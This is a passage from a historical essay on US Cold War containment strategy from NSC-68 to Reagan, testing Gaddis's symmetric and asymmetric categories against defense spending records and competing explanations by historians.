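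Even if something was deterring the Soviets, it may not have been the threat of massive retaliation. NSC 162/2 listed the American capacity to retaliate as only one of four reasons why a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely. The others were doubtful prospects of victory, the change of leaders after Stalin's death, and unrest in Eastern Europe. The document also said that the build-up of Western strength since 1950, which included the troops Eisenhower wanted to cut, might well have prevented further open attacks.

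Seven peaceful years also don't show that the policy was safe. Even with a 1 percent risk of nuclear war each year, the country would have had a 93 percent chance of avoiding one for seven years. Brands thinks the policy "verged on the irrational" and that Eisenhower held it back only "with difficulty". The record does count against the critics' more alarming predictions, since the Soviet Union did not seize a major American ally once it could hit American cities. But events in Indochina and the Tachens fit the critics' narrower claim that nuclear threats would do little to protect places of minor importance or stop internal revolts.

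## Later swings from Kennedy to Reagan

John F. Kennedy agreed with the critics. Soon after taking office in 1961, he warned Congress, in a remark quoted in Time's *Defense*, that the free world could be "nibbled away at the periphery" as well as attacked with nuclear weapons. His policy of flexible response called for forces that could fight at every level of violence, so a president would not have to choose between giving way and starting a nuclear war. Those forces would cost more, and Kennedy rejected Eisenhower's reason for doing without them.

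### Flexible response

In his *Special Message to the Congress on Budget and Fiscal Policy*, Kennedy (1961) wrote that the nation could afford whatever had to be done up to the limit of its economic capacity, "a limit we have not even approached for several years". Four days later he told Congress that American arms had to match American commitments "without being bound by arbitrary budget ceilings".

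Kennedy's economists followed John Maynard Keynes, who had argued that government spending can put idle workers and factories to use. In early 1961, nearly 7 percent of the labor force was unemployed, and the Council of Economic Advisers thought the economy was producing about $50 billion a year less than it could. Paul Samuelson, who advised Kennedy before the inauguration, told him that extra defense spending would help the economy if the programs were desirable for their own sake. Samuelson's argument was more careful than Keyserling's in 1950, because he left it to others to show that the military needed the money. Evers, in his Reason review, credits Gaddis with showing more clearly than earlier historians that Keynesian economics led directly to much larger military budgets.

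However, the first increases were small. A U.S. State Department document from early 1961 shows a proposal to add $2 billion, or about 5 percent, to the $41.8 billion Eisenhower had requested for fiscal 1962. More than half of the addition was for buying weapons. Papers Past's *Kennedy Calls for Huge Expenditure* reported that in May Kennedy asked for a Marine Corps of 190,000, more special forces and another $225 million in military aid. He made his largest request in July, during the Berlin crisis, seeking a further $3.2 billion and an increase in the Army from 875,000 to about a million.

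In early 1965 Lyndon Johnson told Congress that ready-to-fire nuclear power had tripled in four years, according to Time's *Defense More for Less* (1965). Yet he expected to spend only about $49 billion that fiscal year, roughly what Eisenhower had spent in 1960. Ground forces had grown too. Figures in an article by two former Defense Department officials, Paul Warnke and Leslie Gelb, imply a rise from 14 combat-ready divisions at the end of Eisenhower's term to about 19 in 1965. Senator Edmund Muskie placed the article in the Congressional Record in *The Need for a Defense Policy* (1970). Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had paid for some of this growth by retiring old bombers and canceling weapons. Before Vietnam, then, savings elsewhere in the budget contributed almost as much to flexible response as extra money did.

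Flexible response seemed to work in October 1962, when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He blockaded the island instead of bombing it or accepting the missiles, and Khrushchev withdrew them. But the Navy could have mounted a blockade under Eisenhower too. Kennedy also secretly promised, as a concession, to remove similar American missiles from Turkey, according to American Foreign Relations' *Later Applications of Containment*.

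In Europe the policy may have changed much less than the speeches did. Francis Gavin (2001) made this objection in *The Myth of Flexible Response* and returned to it in a 2012 book, reviewed in Hymans, Long and colleagues (2013), *H-Diplo Roundtable Review*. In his review, Austin Long summarizes Gavin as arguing that Kennedy never committed himself to a serious conventional defense of NATO and still relied on using nuclear weapons first, because he worried about losing gold. American soldiers in Germany spent dollars that foreign governments could exchange for American gold. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, adds that NATO's war plans kept depending on massive nuclear strikes even after the alliance formally adopted flexible response in 1967.

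Kennedy's own record supports Gavin, since Kennedy increased the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe by about 60 percent. The gold problem also shows that American means depended on more than the economy's capacity, because using idle factories to make more rifles would not supply the gold to cover the dollars American soldiers spent abroad.

Gavin's objection concerns Europe, though. In Asia, Kennedy and Johnson had more non-nuclear forces than Eisenhower had wanted, and they used them. The Joint History Office (2011), which publishes the official history of the Joint Chiefs, says that policymakers in the early 1960s believed a failure anywhere would have repercussions everywhere. That belief, which had already appeared in NSC-68, made it hard to treat South Vietnam as peripheral.

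### Vietnam, 1961 to 1968

South Vietnam faced a communist insurgency that North Vietnam directed and supplied. Kennedy sent military advisers, and in 1965 Johnson sent combat troops and began sustained bombing of the North. The table gives troop numbers for the end of each year but costs by fiscal year, so most of the 1965 build-up falls in fiscal 1966.

| Year | US troops in South Vietnam | US deaths during the year | Cost of the war |
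|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 3,200 | 16 | Not counted separately |
| 1962 | 11,300 | 53 | Not counted separately |
| 1963 | 16,300 | 122 | Not counted separately |
| 1964 | 23,300 | 216 | Not counted separately |
| 1965 | 184,300 | 1,928 | $0.1 billion |
| 1966 | 385,300 | 6,350 | $5.8 billion |
| 1967 | 485,600 | 11,363 | $20.1 billion |
| 1968 | 536,100 | 16,899 | $26.5 billion |

These costs include some forces the United States would have paid for in peacetime. The extra cost of the war was about $23 billion in 1968, according to Defense Department figures cited by Warnke and Gelb.

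In his Hoover Institution essay, Gaddis writes that Johnson justified the Vietnam War in the belief that American means could expand as needed while those of a seemingly insignificant opponent could not. American means did expand for at least three years, with defense outlays rising from about $51 billion in fiscal 1965 to about $82 billion in 1968. But North Vietnam could also expand its means, because it received weapons from the Soviet Union and China and was willing to take enormous losses.

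Johnson also limited where Americans could fight. He did not invade North Vietnam, because he feared that China would send its army as it had in Korea, and he kept American ground troops largely inside the South. The communists could attack there, withdraw into the countryside or across a border, and wait. In May 1967 Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, told McNamara that the communists had started the shooting in more than 90 percent of company-sized firefights. He thought that because they mostly chose when to fight, they could probably hold their losses to about 2,000 a week however many troops the Americans sent.

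That is about 104,000 a year. About 200,000 young men reached military age in North Vietnam each year, and the insurgents also recruited in the South. If Enthoven was right, the communists could fight at that rate indefinitely, and a larger American army would not change the result. By the end of 1967 the United States had more than twenty times as many troops in Vietnam as in 1964 and still could not control the pace of the war.

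The bombing of North Vietnam had a similar problem. The Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the United States spent $9.60 for every dollar of damage it did in 1966, up from $6.60 in 1965. Hanoi's allies could replace much of what the bombs destroyed for far less than the bombing cost.

American means stopped growing after January 1968, when the communists attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive. They suffered heavy losses, but the scale of the attack shocked Americans who had heard that the war was going well. The military chiefs then proposed sending 206,000 more troops, which would have required calling up the reserves. Johnson sent only a small fraction, and on March 31 he cut back the bombing and announced that he would not run for another term. He had already put off a general tax increase until 1968, when inflation passed 4 percent and the deficit reached $25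 billion. The economy could have supported a bigger war, but Johnson doubted that the public would. Eisenhower had predicted that the public would not support any long effort.

The war also used up forces that backed other promises. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, General Earle Wheeler told Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, that giving Southeast Asia priority had reduced the readiness of American forces elsewhere. OSD Historical Office's *Conventional Forces Budgets*, part of the Defense Department's official history, traces some of this decline to Johnson's refusal to call up the reserves, which meant that commanders in Vietnam had to take people and equipment from other commands, above all from the Seventh Army in Germany.

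In April 1969 North Korean fighters shot down an American reconnaissance plane, and Richard Nixon, president since January, wanted to retaliate. *Melvin Laird and Nixon's Quest for a Post-Vietnam Foreign Policy* (Hunt, 2014) describes how Laird, the secretary of defense, argued that retaliation could start a second war for which the country lacked troops, equipment and ammunition. Nixon backed down. Because the flexible forces were in Vietnam, a president again had to choose between escalating and doing nothing in Korea.

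### Other explanations of the failure

According to the Nixon Foundation, Nixon blamed Johnson for joining the war too late and with too little force at the start, which he thought condemned the country to "a long war and a grinding war". The criticism has some merit, because a gradual build-up gave Hanoi time to adapt to each step. But the danger of Chinese intervention, which held Johnson back, was real. China sent about 320,000 support troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, and it might have done more if American troops had gone north. Nixon later bombed the North more heavily, and in January 1973 he got a peace agreement. It let the last American troops go home but allowed a large North Vietnamese army to stay in the South, so it is weak evidence that greater force would have saved South Vietnam.

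In *Dereliction of Duty*, H. R. McMaster, then an Army officer, blames the people in Washington. He uses the Joint Chiefs' records to argue that Johnson and McNamara deceived the public and Congress as they took the country to war, while the chiefs failed to speak up. His account explains how the government avoided openly choosing between a much larger war and withdrawal. It does not show that an honest debate would have found a way to win, and it is compatible with Gaddis's account of what happened once the troops were there.

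Warnke and Gelb blamed the commitment itself. The United States had first opposed the Vietnamese communists partly to support the French government, and later to contain China. Warnke and Gelb doubted that the war still served either purpose, and thought most successful insurgencies won on their merits. In their view, American troops could not make up for a government that had failed its own people. Kennan made much the same case to the Senate in 1966, when he argued that containment did not suit Vietnam.

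This last explanation is the most persuasive of the three, and it implies that symmetric containment was partly to blame. Officials who consider no place peripheral have little reason to ask whether a particular government is worth defending or can be defended. Johnson's method is harder to judge from one war. The United States also fought a limited war at roughly its opponent's level in Korea, and South Korea survived. But the communist armies in Korea eventually had to attack across a defended front, where American artillery and aircraft could reach them. Vietnam is therefore strong evidence against matching an opponent who can refuse to fight, but weaker evidence when the opponent has to take and hold ground.

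North Vietnam conquered the South in April 1975. Communists also took over Laos and Cambodia that year, but not Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia, and both NATO and the American alliance with Japan survived. The losses beyond Vietnam were much smaller than many supporters of the war had feared. Some supporters reply that ten years of American fighting gave the other countries time to grow stronger, but that claim is hard to test.

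### From two and a half wars to one and a half

When Nixon took office, the United States had half a million troops in Vietnam and Congress wanted defense cuts. His policy of training and equipping the South Vietnamese to take over the fighting cut the American force from 540,000 to about 69,000 during Laird's four years as defense secretary, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nixon also changed the number of wars that American forces had to prepare for.

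McNamara's planners had prepared for two and a half wars at once: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia and a small conflict somewhere else. In the autumn of 1969 Henry Kissinger set out three serious options in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*. Nixon could keep this standard, prepare for a major war in either Europe or Asia but not both together, or stop preparing to fight a full-scale Chinese attack. The third option would remove ten divisions and 2,200 tactical aircraft, and Kissinger warned that it might look like "a headlong retreat from our commitments". He recommended the second, because he thought simultaneous attacks were unlikely and that ground forces should not try to meet them anyway. It would also leave money for new domestic programs. Nixon approved it.

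The saving comes from assigning the same soldiers to two possible wars. Suppose a war in Europe needs 10 divisions, a war with China needs 7 and a small war needs 2. A government that prepares for all three at once needs 19 divisions. If it assumes that only one of the large wars will happen at a time, it needs 12, because the 10 it keeps for Europe could go to Asia instead.

The risk of this depends on whether the wars are independent. If each large war has a 2 percent chance of starting in a given year and neither affects the other, the chance of both is 0.04 percent. But the second opponent might attack because American troops are already busy. If a war with one raises the chance of war with the other to 25 percent, the chance of both in a year is about 1 percent, or 25 times as high. Warnke and Gelb worried about this kind of opportunism. They wanted enough troops to resist the first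 steps of two attacks at once, but not enough to fight two long wars.

Nixon did not shorten the list of commitments. In his 1970 report to Congress, *United States Foreign Policy for the 1970's*, he wrote that "our interests must shape our commitments, rather than the other way around", but he also promised to maintain existing ones. The same report set out the Nixon Doctrine, under which the United States would help defend its allies but would no longer "undertake all the defense" of the free world. Allies would have to supply more of the soldiers, as Kennan and Eisenhower had hoped. Laird pressed the Europeans to do so, but by Hunt's account this had little effect. In his 1971 report, *The Record of Implementation*, Nixon denied that the doctrine meant "heedless withdrawal" and defended keeping American forces in Europe at their current level.

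Warnke and Gelb objected that Nixon had changed the planning standard without re-examining more than forty promises to defend other countries. They wanted to treat a promise as binding only when Soviet or Chinese forces threatened the ally, and to leave governments to deal with their own revolts. But they did not expect this alone to save money. They wrote that their principles could justify a defense budget of $40 billion or $80 billion, because the cost also depends on the weapons a country buys and the kind of war it plans to fight. In 1970, defense spending outside Vietnam was still about $57 billion, close to its level before Nixon dropped one of the wars from the standard. Inflation, higher pay and new weapons had absorbed much of the expected savings.

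In a January 1970 article, Graham Allison, Ernest May and Adam Yarmolinsky had proposed working in the other direction, by cutting the Army and Marines to 14 divisions, as under Eisenhower. One reason was that a president with fewer troops would find it easier to stay out of wars. Warnke and Gelb doubted this. They pointed out that Eisenhower had resisted his advisers over Dien Bien Phu, and concluded that a president's views matter more than the size of the army. Eisenhower's record gives both sides some support. He kept out of Indochina with a larger army than the one Kennedy inherited, but he also told the National Security Council that he dreaded scattering it.

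The Army shrank sharply as the war and conscription ended. It fell from 1.57 million soldiers and 19 divisions in fiscal 1968 to just over 800,000 soldiers and 13 divisions in 1973, according to the OSD Historical Office. Lowering the standard had not closed the gap, because the means had fallen even further. An Army War College study found 13 divisions too few even for one and a half wars. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed with the Army's chief of staff to form three more divisions with almost no extra soldiers, partly by moving support work to the reserves.

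### China and arms control

Nixon adopted the lower standard before relations with China improved. The Soviet Union and China had become enemies during the 1960s, and in 1969 their troops fought on the border. Hunt writes that Nixon saw the split as a unique opportunity. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

Making peace with an opponent can close part of the gap between commitments and means without new spending or dropped commitments. Suppose three of the ten commitments in the earlier example exist mainly because of one opponent. If the government makes peace with that opponent and each of the three then needs only 1 unit instead of 3, the total needed falls from 30 to 24 and the gap from 10 to 4. If the hostility returned, those three would need 3 units each again.

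Budget pressure led the United States to scale back its military planning in Asia before its relations with China improved. Nautilus Institute's *1970 CINCPAC China Assessment*, which draws on the records of the American command in the Pacific, shows that planners dropped some requirements for countering major communist attacks in Asia in 1970 because of budget cuts and the cost of Vietnam. After Nixon's visit to China, the United States could also remove forces already in place. In 1974 it withdrew its nuclear weapons from Taiwan, along with the fighter squadron that would have delivered them, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment*. The improvement in relations hurt Taiwan, which lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and could no longer be sure of American support.

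The Sino-Soviet split also helped the United States, though it added to the Soviet Union's burdens more than it reduced NATO's. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had put more than 40 divisions near the Chinese border, where they were not available for Europe. But it improved its forces in Central Europe at the same time, so the United States could not safely reduce its own there.

Nixon also sought agreements with Moscow. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first strategic arms limitation agreements (SALT), which restricted missile defenses and froze the number of long-range missile launchers. In the Hymans and colleagues review, Long summarizes Gavin's finding that Nixon and Kissinger disliked nuclear parity because they thought American promises to defend Europe were believable only with nuclear superiority. They could not get the money or political support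 to regain superiority, so they tried to limit both sides. The savings were modest. Laird would support the agreements only if Congress paid for new weapons, and the agreements did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries kept adding warheads.

Kissinger hoped to use trade and arms control as rewards for Soviet restraint elsewhere, an approach he called linkage. Soviet leaders wanted the rewards but did not accept that détente ruled out helping revolutionaries. They kept supplying North Vietnam, and in 1975 they backed a Cuban expedition to Angola. Laird had doubted from the start that détente would change much. By the 1976 election, Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, had stopped using the word.

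### Carter and Reagan

Jimmy Carter switched from trimming commitments to raising means within a single term. He took office in 1977 promising to trim the defense budget and withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. In 1979 he suspended the withdrawal, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December he asked for higher defense spending and committed the United States to defend the Persian Gulf.

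Ronald Reagan went much further in raising the means. Defense outlays grew from $158 billion in fiscal 1981 to $282 billion in 1987, well ahead of inflation. Because he also cut taxes, the deficit reached about 6 percent of national output in fiscal 1983, more than twice the share that had alarmed Eisenhower's advisers thirty years earlier. Reagan thought, as NSC-68 had argued, that the country could afford whatever strength it needed.

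But he did not let Moscow choose where to use it. Gaddis's Hoover Institution essay lists Reagan's initiatives, including a 600-ship navy, covert action and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles. SDI moved the competition toward electronics and computing, where the United States was far ahead. Under the Reagan Doctrine, the United States armed rebels against Soviet-backed governments. In Afghanistan, about 100,000 Soviet soldiers were in roughly the same position as the Americans had been in Vietnam. They were fighting guerrillas who could withdraw across a border and whose foreign suppliers spent far less than the Soviet army did.

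Reagan also backed away from a conflict in Lebanon. In October 1983 a truck bomb there killed 241 American servicemen serving in a peacekeeping force. Reagan invaded the small island of Grenada that same week, but within a few months he pulled the troops out of Lebanon instead of sending more.

Gaddis concedes in the essay that Reagan broke the pattern, but he does not think this refutes his distinction, because he never meant it as a general theory. That is fair, but if the distinction only describes earlier presidents, it cannot show that a government which believes its means can grow must also let its opponent choose where they compete. Reagan kept the two decisions separate, and nothing obvious had prevented Johnson from doing the same.

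Gaddis thinks Reagan came closer than any other president to achieving containment's original aim of changing Soviet conduct. He is less sure that Reagan's strategy caused the change. He asks whether Reagan was "just lucky" and events inside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe did more to shape the outcome, and answers that it was "probably some of both".

There are good reasons for the doubt. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and the price of oil, its main export, fell by more than half in 1986. CIA estimates show Soviet military spending growing fairly slowly in the 1980s, with no surge to match Reagan's. The popular claim that he forced Moscow to spend itself into ruin is therefore weak. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, also chose reforms that other members of the leadership might have refused. Still, SDI plainly worried him. At Reykjavik in October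 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. A few months later Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and in December 1987 the two men signed a treaty to destroy all such missiles on both sides.

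## What made policy swing, and whether the pattern is real

Historians have offered three main explanations for the swings in policy: shocks from abroad, changes in economic doctrine, and domestic politics. Any of these could explain Reagan's build-up, which followed a Soviet invasion, the arrival of economists who expected tax cuts to speed up growth, and a change of party in the White House. Most of the earlier changes in policy also have more than one plausible explanation.

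The explanations differ most clearly in when they predict policy will change. If shocks drove policy, military spending should rise soon after an alarming event, whoever is in office. If economic doctrine drove it, spending should rise when officials who think the economy can support more defense take charge of economic policy, and fall when believers in balanced budgets replace them. If domestic politics drove it, policy should change when power passes between parties, or between factions inside an administration, even if little has happened abroad.

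The year before the Korean War is the best test of what made policy swing, because Truman was president throughout while the news from abroad, his economists and his other advisers changed at different times.

### The shocks of autumn 1949

The usual account of NSC-68 begins with two events in 1949. Truman announced on September 23 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic of China on October 1. *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997) quotes the historian Samuel Wells, who wrote that such events struck the United States like "a series of hammer blows". Wells thought they led officials to write NSC-68, but that Truman, who disliked deficits, held back on military spending until North Korea attacked. Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) gives a similar account but puts less weight on the bomb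 and more on Western Europe's shortage of dollars. Both historians think Truman would not have accepted a large increase in military spending without the Korean War.

Fordham, a political scientist, traced the sequence of decisions and found that defense cuts followed the shocks. In the summer of 1949, Frank Pace, the budget director, proposed reducing the military budget for fiscal 1951 from $15 billion to $13 billion. Truman approved the cuts on September 30, one week after announcing the Soviet test. At a National Security Council meeting that day, Edwin Nourse, chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, said that large deficits in good times were "no less a risk than our diplomatic or military risks". The budget Truman sent to Congress in January 1950 kept nearly all of Pace's reductions.

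Officials also seem to have been less alarmed than Wells suggests. The CIA had warned in July 1948 that the Chinese Nationalist government could collapse at any time. In October 1949 the State Department's secret review of world events found no sign that having the bomb had changed Soviet foreign policy, and someone underlined that sentence in red in Truman's copy. In February 1950 Kennan wrote that the Soviet bomb "adds no new fundamental element to the picture".

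The people who wanted to spend more had mostly made up their minds earlier. In the spring of 1949 Nitze had worked with European officials who estimated that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion, and he feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid. In August, before anyone in Washington knew of the Soviet test, Keyserling told Truman that the economy could sustain whatever military spending the country's objectives required.

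The September decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials had been preparing the cuts since July and a government rarely rewrites its budget in a week. The January budget is better evidence, since Truman had had more than three months to change his mind. But at the end of that month, in light of Soviet nuclear capabilities, he ordered the review that produced NSC-68. So the Soviet bomb probably helped bring about NSC-68, although it did not raise the budget.

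China's effect is harder to trace. Officials had expected the Nationalists to lose, but Republicans still blamed Truman for "losing" China, which made it more dangerous for him to look weak. An event abroad can change policy this way even if the government learns nothing new from it.

### New advisers in the spring of 1950

Fordham attributes the change in policy to a change in people. Nourse resigned in November 1949 after quarreling with Keyserling about defense spending, and Keyserling became acting chairman. In January Acheson replaced Kennan with Nitze. Kennan had thought that two or three Marine divisions would be enough for the military side of containment.

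The next opponent to be moved was Pace, the budget director, who had reportedly read NSC-68 and told Nitze that the economy could not stand the expense. On March 26 James Webb, the under secretary of state, interrupted Truman's vacation in Florida to show him NSC-68 and suggested making Pace secretary of the army. Truman agreed, and the new budget director, Frederick Lawton, mostly stayed out of the argument. Louis Johnson was still secretary of defense, but the military chiefs and the civilian heads of the three services had all endorsed the paper while he was abroad.

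By April, Truman was hearing very different advice than he had in September. Charles Murphy, the White House counsel, recalled that when officials working on NSC-68 asked how much the country could afford, Keyserling always answered, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet."

Fordham adds an electoral motive. Prominent bankers and businessmen with international interests, among them Averell Harriman and Robert Lovett, supported NSC-68, and Fordham argues that some of them might have backed a Republican in 1952 if Truman had rejected it. This is plausible, but it is an inference about Truman's thinking that no statement from Truman supports.

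The new appointments are also hard to treat purely as a cause. Truman agreed to move Pace at the meeting where Webb showed him NSC-68, so he may already have been leaning toward rearmament. Nourse's departure is clearer evidence, because he chose to leave before anyone began writing NSC-68.

Economic doctrine had little effect without political power. Keyserling made his case to Truman in August 1949, and a month later Truman approved the cuts anyway. The argument began to affect policy once Keyserling ran the Council of Economic Advisers and the State Department wanted to use it.

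### Did Truman decide before Korea?

It is harder to tell whether Truman had accepted rearmament before North Korea invaded on June 25, 1950. Fordham thinks he had, and relies mostly on what Truman's advisers said and did. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that NSC-68 became national policy after the National Security Council discussed it in April. The same month, Johnson admitted to colleagues at the Defense Department that he and Truman had agreed to end his campaign to hold down spending. Murphy was planning a presidential speech based on NSC-68, and officials sped up the cost estimates so that Truman could give the speech in early June.

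In November 1949 a White House aide listed the "top musts" of Truman's legislative program. His list of urgent bills from the end of May 1950 left out national health insurance, the farm subsidy plan and the repeal of a law restricting unions. NSC-68 had recommended postponing desirable domestic programs if rearmament required it. On June 8 Sidney Souers, a former secretary of the National Security Council, suggested bringing Harriman into the White House, partly to coordinate the "implementation" of NSC-68. Truman liked the idea, and Harriman started work nine days before the invasion of South Korea.

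Truman was telling reporters the opposite. On May 4, he said, "The defense budget next year will be smaller than it is this year," and that the administration was "not alarmed in any sense of the word" (Truman Library, *President's News Conference*). A reporter raised the subject again on May 25, after a London conference had prompted talk of higher defense spending (Truman Library, 1950). The Charlotte News (1950) reported that Truman answered that the next budget would be below the $14 billion planned for the coming year.

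Truman may have been hiding his plans, since Fordham notes that he insisted on keeping them secret, but he could have done that by declining to answer. Instead he twice made a prediction that he would have had to take back within weeks if Murphy's speech had gone ahead. On May 23, in private, he encouraged Budget Bureau officials to question the NSC-68 programs and said the increase was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". That could mean he had accepted a modest build-up, or had not yet accepted any particular one. The shorter list of urgent bills is also ambiguous, because those programs were stuck in Congress and his staff had other reasons to drop them.

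Congress was a further obstacle, since most members wanted more cuts. In April Truman and Acheson announced they would consult five senior Republican senators on foreign policy, but dropped the plan when the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee objected. Many conservative Republicans would not even attend the State Department's informal evenings for members of Congress. Fordham accepts that nobody can know whether Truman would have won the vote without a war.

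Wells keeps to his view in *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, where he describes the war as "driving a massive buildup of US strength". The Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* likewise holds that the war, and the decision to fight it, finally led Truman to sign NSC-68. Acheson can be cited on both sides. He claimed that NSC-68 was already national policy in April, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* quotes his later remark that "Korea saved us".

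The two views are easier to reconcile if the direction of policy and the size of the budget had different causes. By early June, Truman had probably given up on further cuts and was ready to ask for some increase, but there is no evidence that he had accepted one close to what followed. The change of advisers is a good explanation for the new direction, while the war explains the size of the increase and why Congress was willing to pay for it.

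Spending figures cannot show what Truman would have done without the Korean War, because fiscal 1950 ended five days after North Korea invaded and the next three fiscal years were all war years.

### What the spending record shows

The figures are more useful for testing the longer pattern. Budget tables from the White House (2020) give national defense outlays for every year as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) and in inflation-adjusted 2012 dollars. Each period below starts with the last fiscal year before the new policy could have much effect.

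| Policy | Fiscal years | Share of GDP | Outlays in 2012 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennan's containment | 1947–1950 | 5.4% to 4.9% | $158 billion to $179 billion |
| NSC-68 and the Korean War | 1950–1953 | 4.9% to 13.8% | $179 billion to $566 billion |
| New Look | 1953–1961 | 13.8% to 9.1% | $566 billion to $402 billion |
| Flexible response before Vietnam | 1961–1965 | 9.1% to 7.1% | $402 billion to $389 billion |
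| Flexible response in Vietnam | 1965–1969 | 7.1% to 8.4% | $389 billion to $529 billion |
| Détente | 1969–1977 | 8.4% to 4.8% | $529 billion to $357 billion |
| Carter | 1977–1981 | 4.8% to 5.0% | $357 billion to $408 billion |
| Reagan | 1981–1989 | 5.0% to 5.5% | $408 billion to $569 billion |

An earlier edition of the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables* puts the 1953 share at 14.2 percent because it uses older, slightly lower estimates of GDP. It shows the same rises and falls.

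The change of 1950 is clear. Real defense spending more than tripled in three years, and no later president undid the increase. Eisenhower returned to asymmetric containment, but spending stayed far above the level under Kennan's strategy. Defense's share of the economy never fell below 9.0 percent under Eisenhower, nearly twice the 1950 level. Real spending reached its lowest point after the Korean War in 1976, when it was still about double the 1950 figure.

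The shift to flexible response in 1961 barely appears in defense spending. Real outlays rose by about 5 percent in Kennedy's first full fiscal year, but by 1965 they were below their starting level, and the share of GDP had fallen every year. Presidents who believed in expandable means therefore did not always spend more. The share rose only after Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam, peaking at 9.1 percent in 1968.

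Most of the large cut in defense spending during détente came from the end of the Vietnam War. Real spending fell by $172 billion between 1969 and 1977, but about $140 billion of that only returned it to its 1965 level. The decline had already begun in fiscal 1969, under Johnson's last full budget.

The increase under Carter and Reagan is different, because the United States was not fighting a major war. Defense spending rose from 4.5 percent of GDP in 1979 to 6.0 percent in 1986, and real outlays rose by half. The increase started before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which then sped it up. Real outlays grew by about 3 percent in fiscal 1979, which ended nearly three months before Soviet troops crossed the border.

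Defense spending as a share of GDP can be misleading on its own. The 1979 share, 4.5 percent, was lower than the 1950 share, but the government was spending more than twice as much in real terms. As under Eisenhower, the economy had grown faster than the defense budget.

### How the explanations hold up after 1950

Shocks sometimes raised spending in peacetime. In early 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and that spring Truman asked Congress for more military money. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June. Defense spending rose from 3.5 percent of GDP in fiscal 1948 to 4.8 percent in 1949, during a period Gaddis counts as asymmetric.

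But a president could also resist a shock. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach them. Eisenhower faced heavy pressure to spend more, yet real defense outlays were about 4 percent lower in fiscal 1960 than in 1957. He sped up missile programs but held total spending down. Truman had similarly resisted pressure in the autumn of 1949. The United States was not fighting a major war at either time.

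Economic doctrine explains the swings less well. Kennedy's Keynesian advisers saw room for more defense spending, but the main stimulus they won was a tax cut, which Congress passed in 1964. Nixon called himself a Keynesian in 1971 while he was cutting defense. Gerald Ford, a conservative who disliked deficits, ran the largest one between the Second World War and the 1980s, 4.1 percent of GDP in 1976, as tax receipts fell in a recession. Evers's claim that Keynesian economics led directly to much larger military budgets therefore fits 1950 far better than 1961.

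Believing that the economy could support more defense spending made an increase easier to justify, but it did not make a president want one. Even Truman returned to restraint while Keyserling was still his chief economist. TIME's *Baffle of the Budget* reports that he held one later defense budget to about $49 billion, $10 billion less than the armed services thought the build-up needed, so the retreat from the full program began before Eisenhower took office.

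Domestic politics best explains the changes in declared strategy. Three of the four changes in Gaddis's scheme, in 1953, 1961 and 1969, came when a new party took the White House, and each new president had campaigned against the previous policy. The 1950 change took place among Truman's advisers, without an election. But four changes are very few, and a new president also brought in new economists and often faced a war or its aftermath. Elections also do not predict the size of the budget very well, because the largest rises and falls before 1979 followed the start and end of wars.

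Gaddis's pattern is therefore clearest in what administrations said about their means and interests. In spending, it appears strongly in the early 1950s, is nearly absent in the early 1960s, and is later hard to separate from the effects of the Vietnam War.

### Was NSC-68 ever carried out?

Gaddis's main example of symmetric containment, NSC-68, is also open to dispute. Trachtenberg (1999) argues in *Making Grand Strategy* that historians are wrong to read it as a defensive policy. Its stated aim was "to check and to roll back the Kremlin's drive for world domination", and its drafters wanted a military lead so large that Soviet leaders would give ground without a shot being fired.

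On this reading, the United States never adopted NSC-68 in practice. The new forces took about two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. In January 1953 Nitze complained that the United States was turning into "a sort of hedge-hog, unattractive to attack" but little worry to anyone beyond its immediate position. Eisenhower cut spending, Dulles opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the administration had settled for defending the existing line.

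The text of NSC-68 supports Trachtenberg's reading of its aims, but he goes too far in saying that the government never tried in practice to do more than defend the status quo. In October 1950 Truman let American and allied troops advance into North Korea to unify the country, and they withdrew only when China attacked. The United States also rearmed, but Truman and Eisenhower gave up the plan to use its new strength to push Soviet power back in Europe.

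Trachtenberg's reading is a problem for Gaddis's categories. A government that builds superior forces to make its opponent retreat is trying to take the initiative, whereas symmetric containment leaves the initiative to the opponent. If Trachtenberg is right, NSC-68 combined growing means with an attempt to choose where to compete, and Reagan was not the first to want both. "Symmetric" would then be a better description of how Truman ended up using his forces than of what the drafters wanted.

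Trachtenberg also doubts that Kennan's article mattered much. He dates the basic policy to July 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted Soviet control of the areas the Soviet army held and resolved to keep the Soviet Union out of the rest of Europe. By early 1946 the same rule covered Japan, Turkey and Iran. He thinks both sides could accept this division except in Germany, where Soviet leaders feared that the Western powers would let West Germany grow too strong. If so, a settlement on Germany might have reduced the danger in Europe more than either a larger army or fewer commitments. His argument is about Europe, though, and bears much less on Korea or Indochina.

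### The aims that stayed the same

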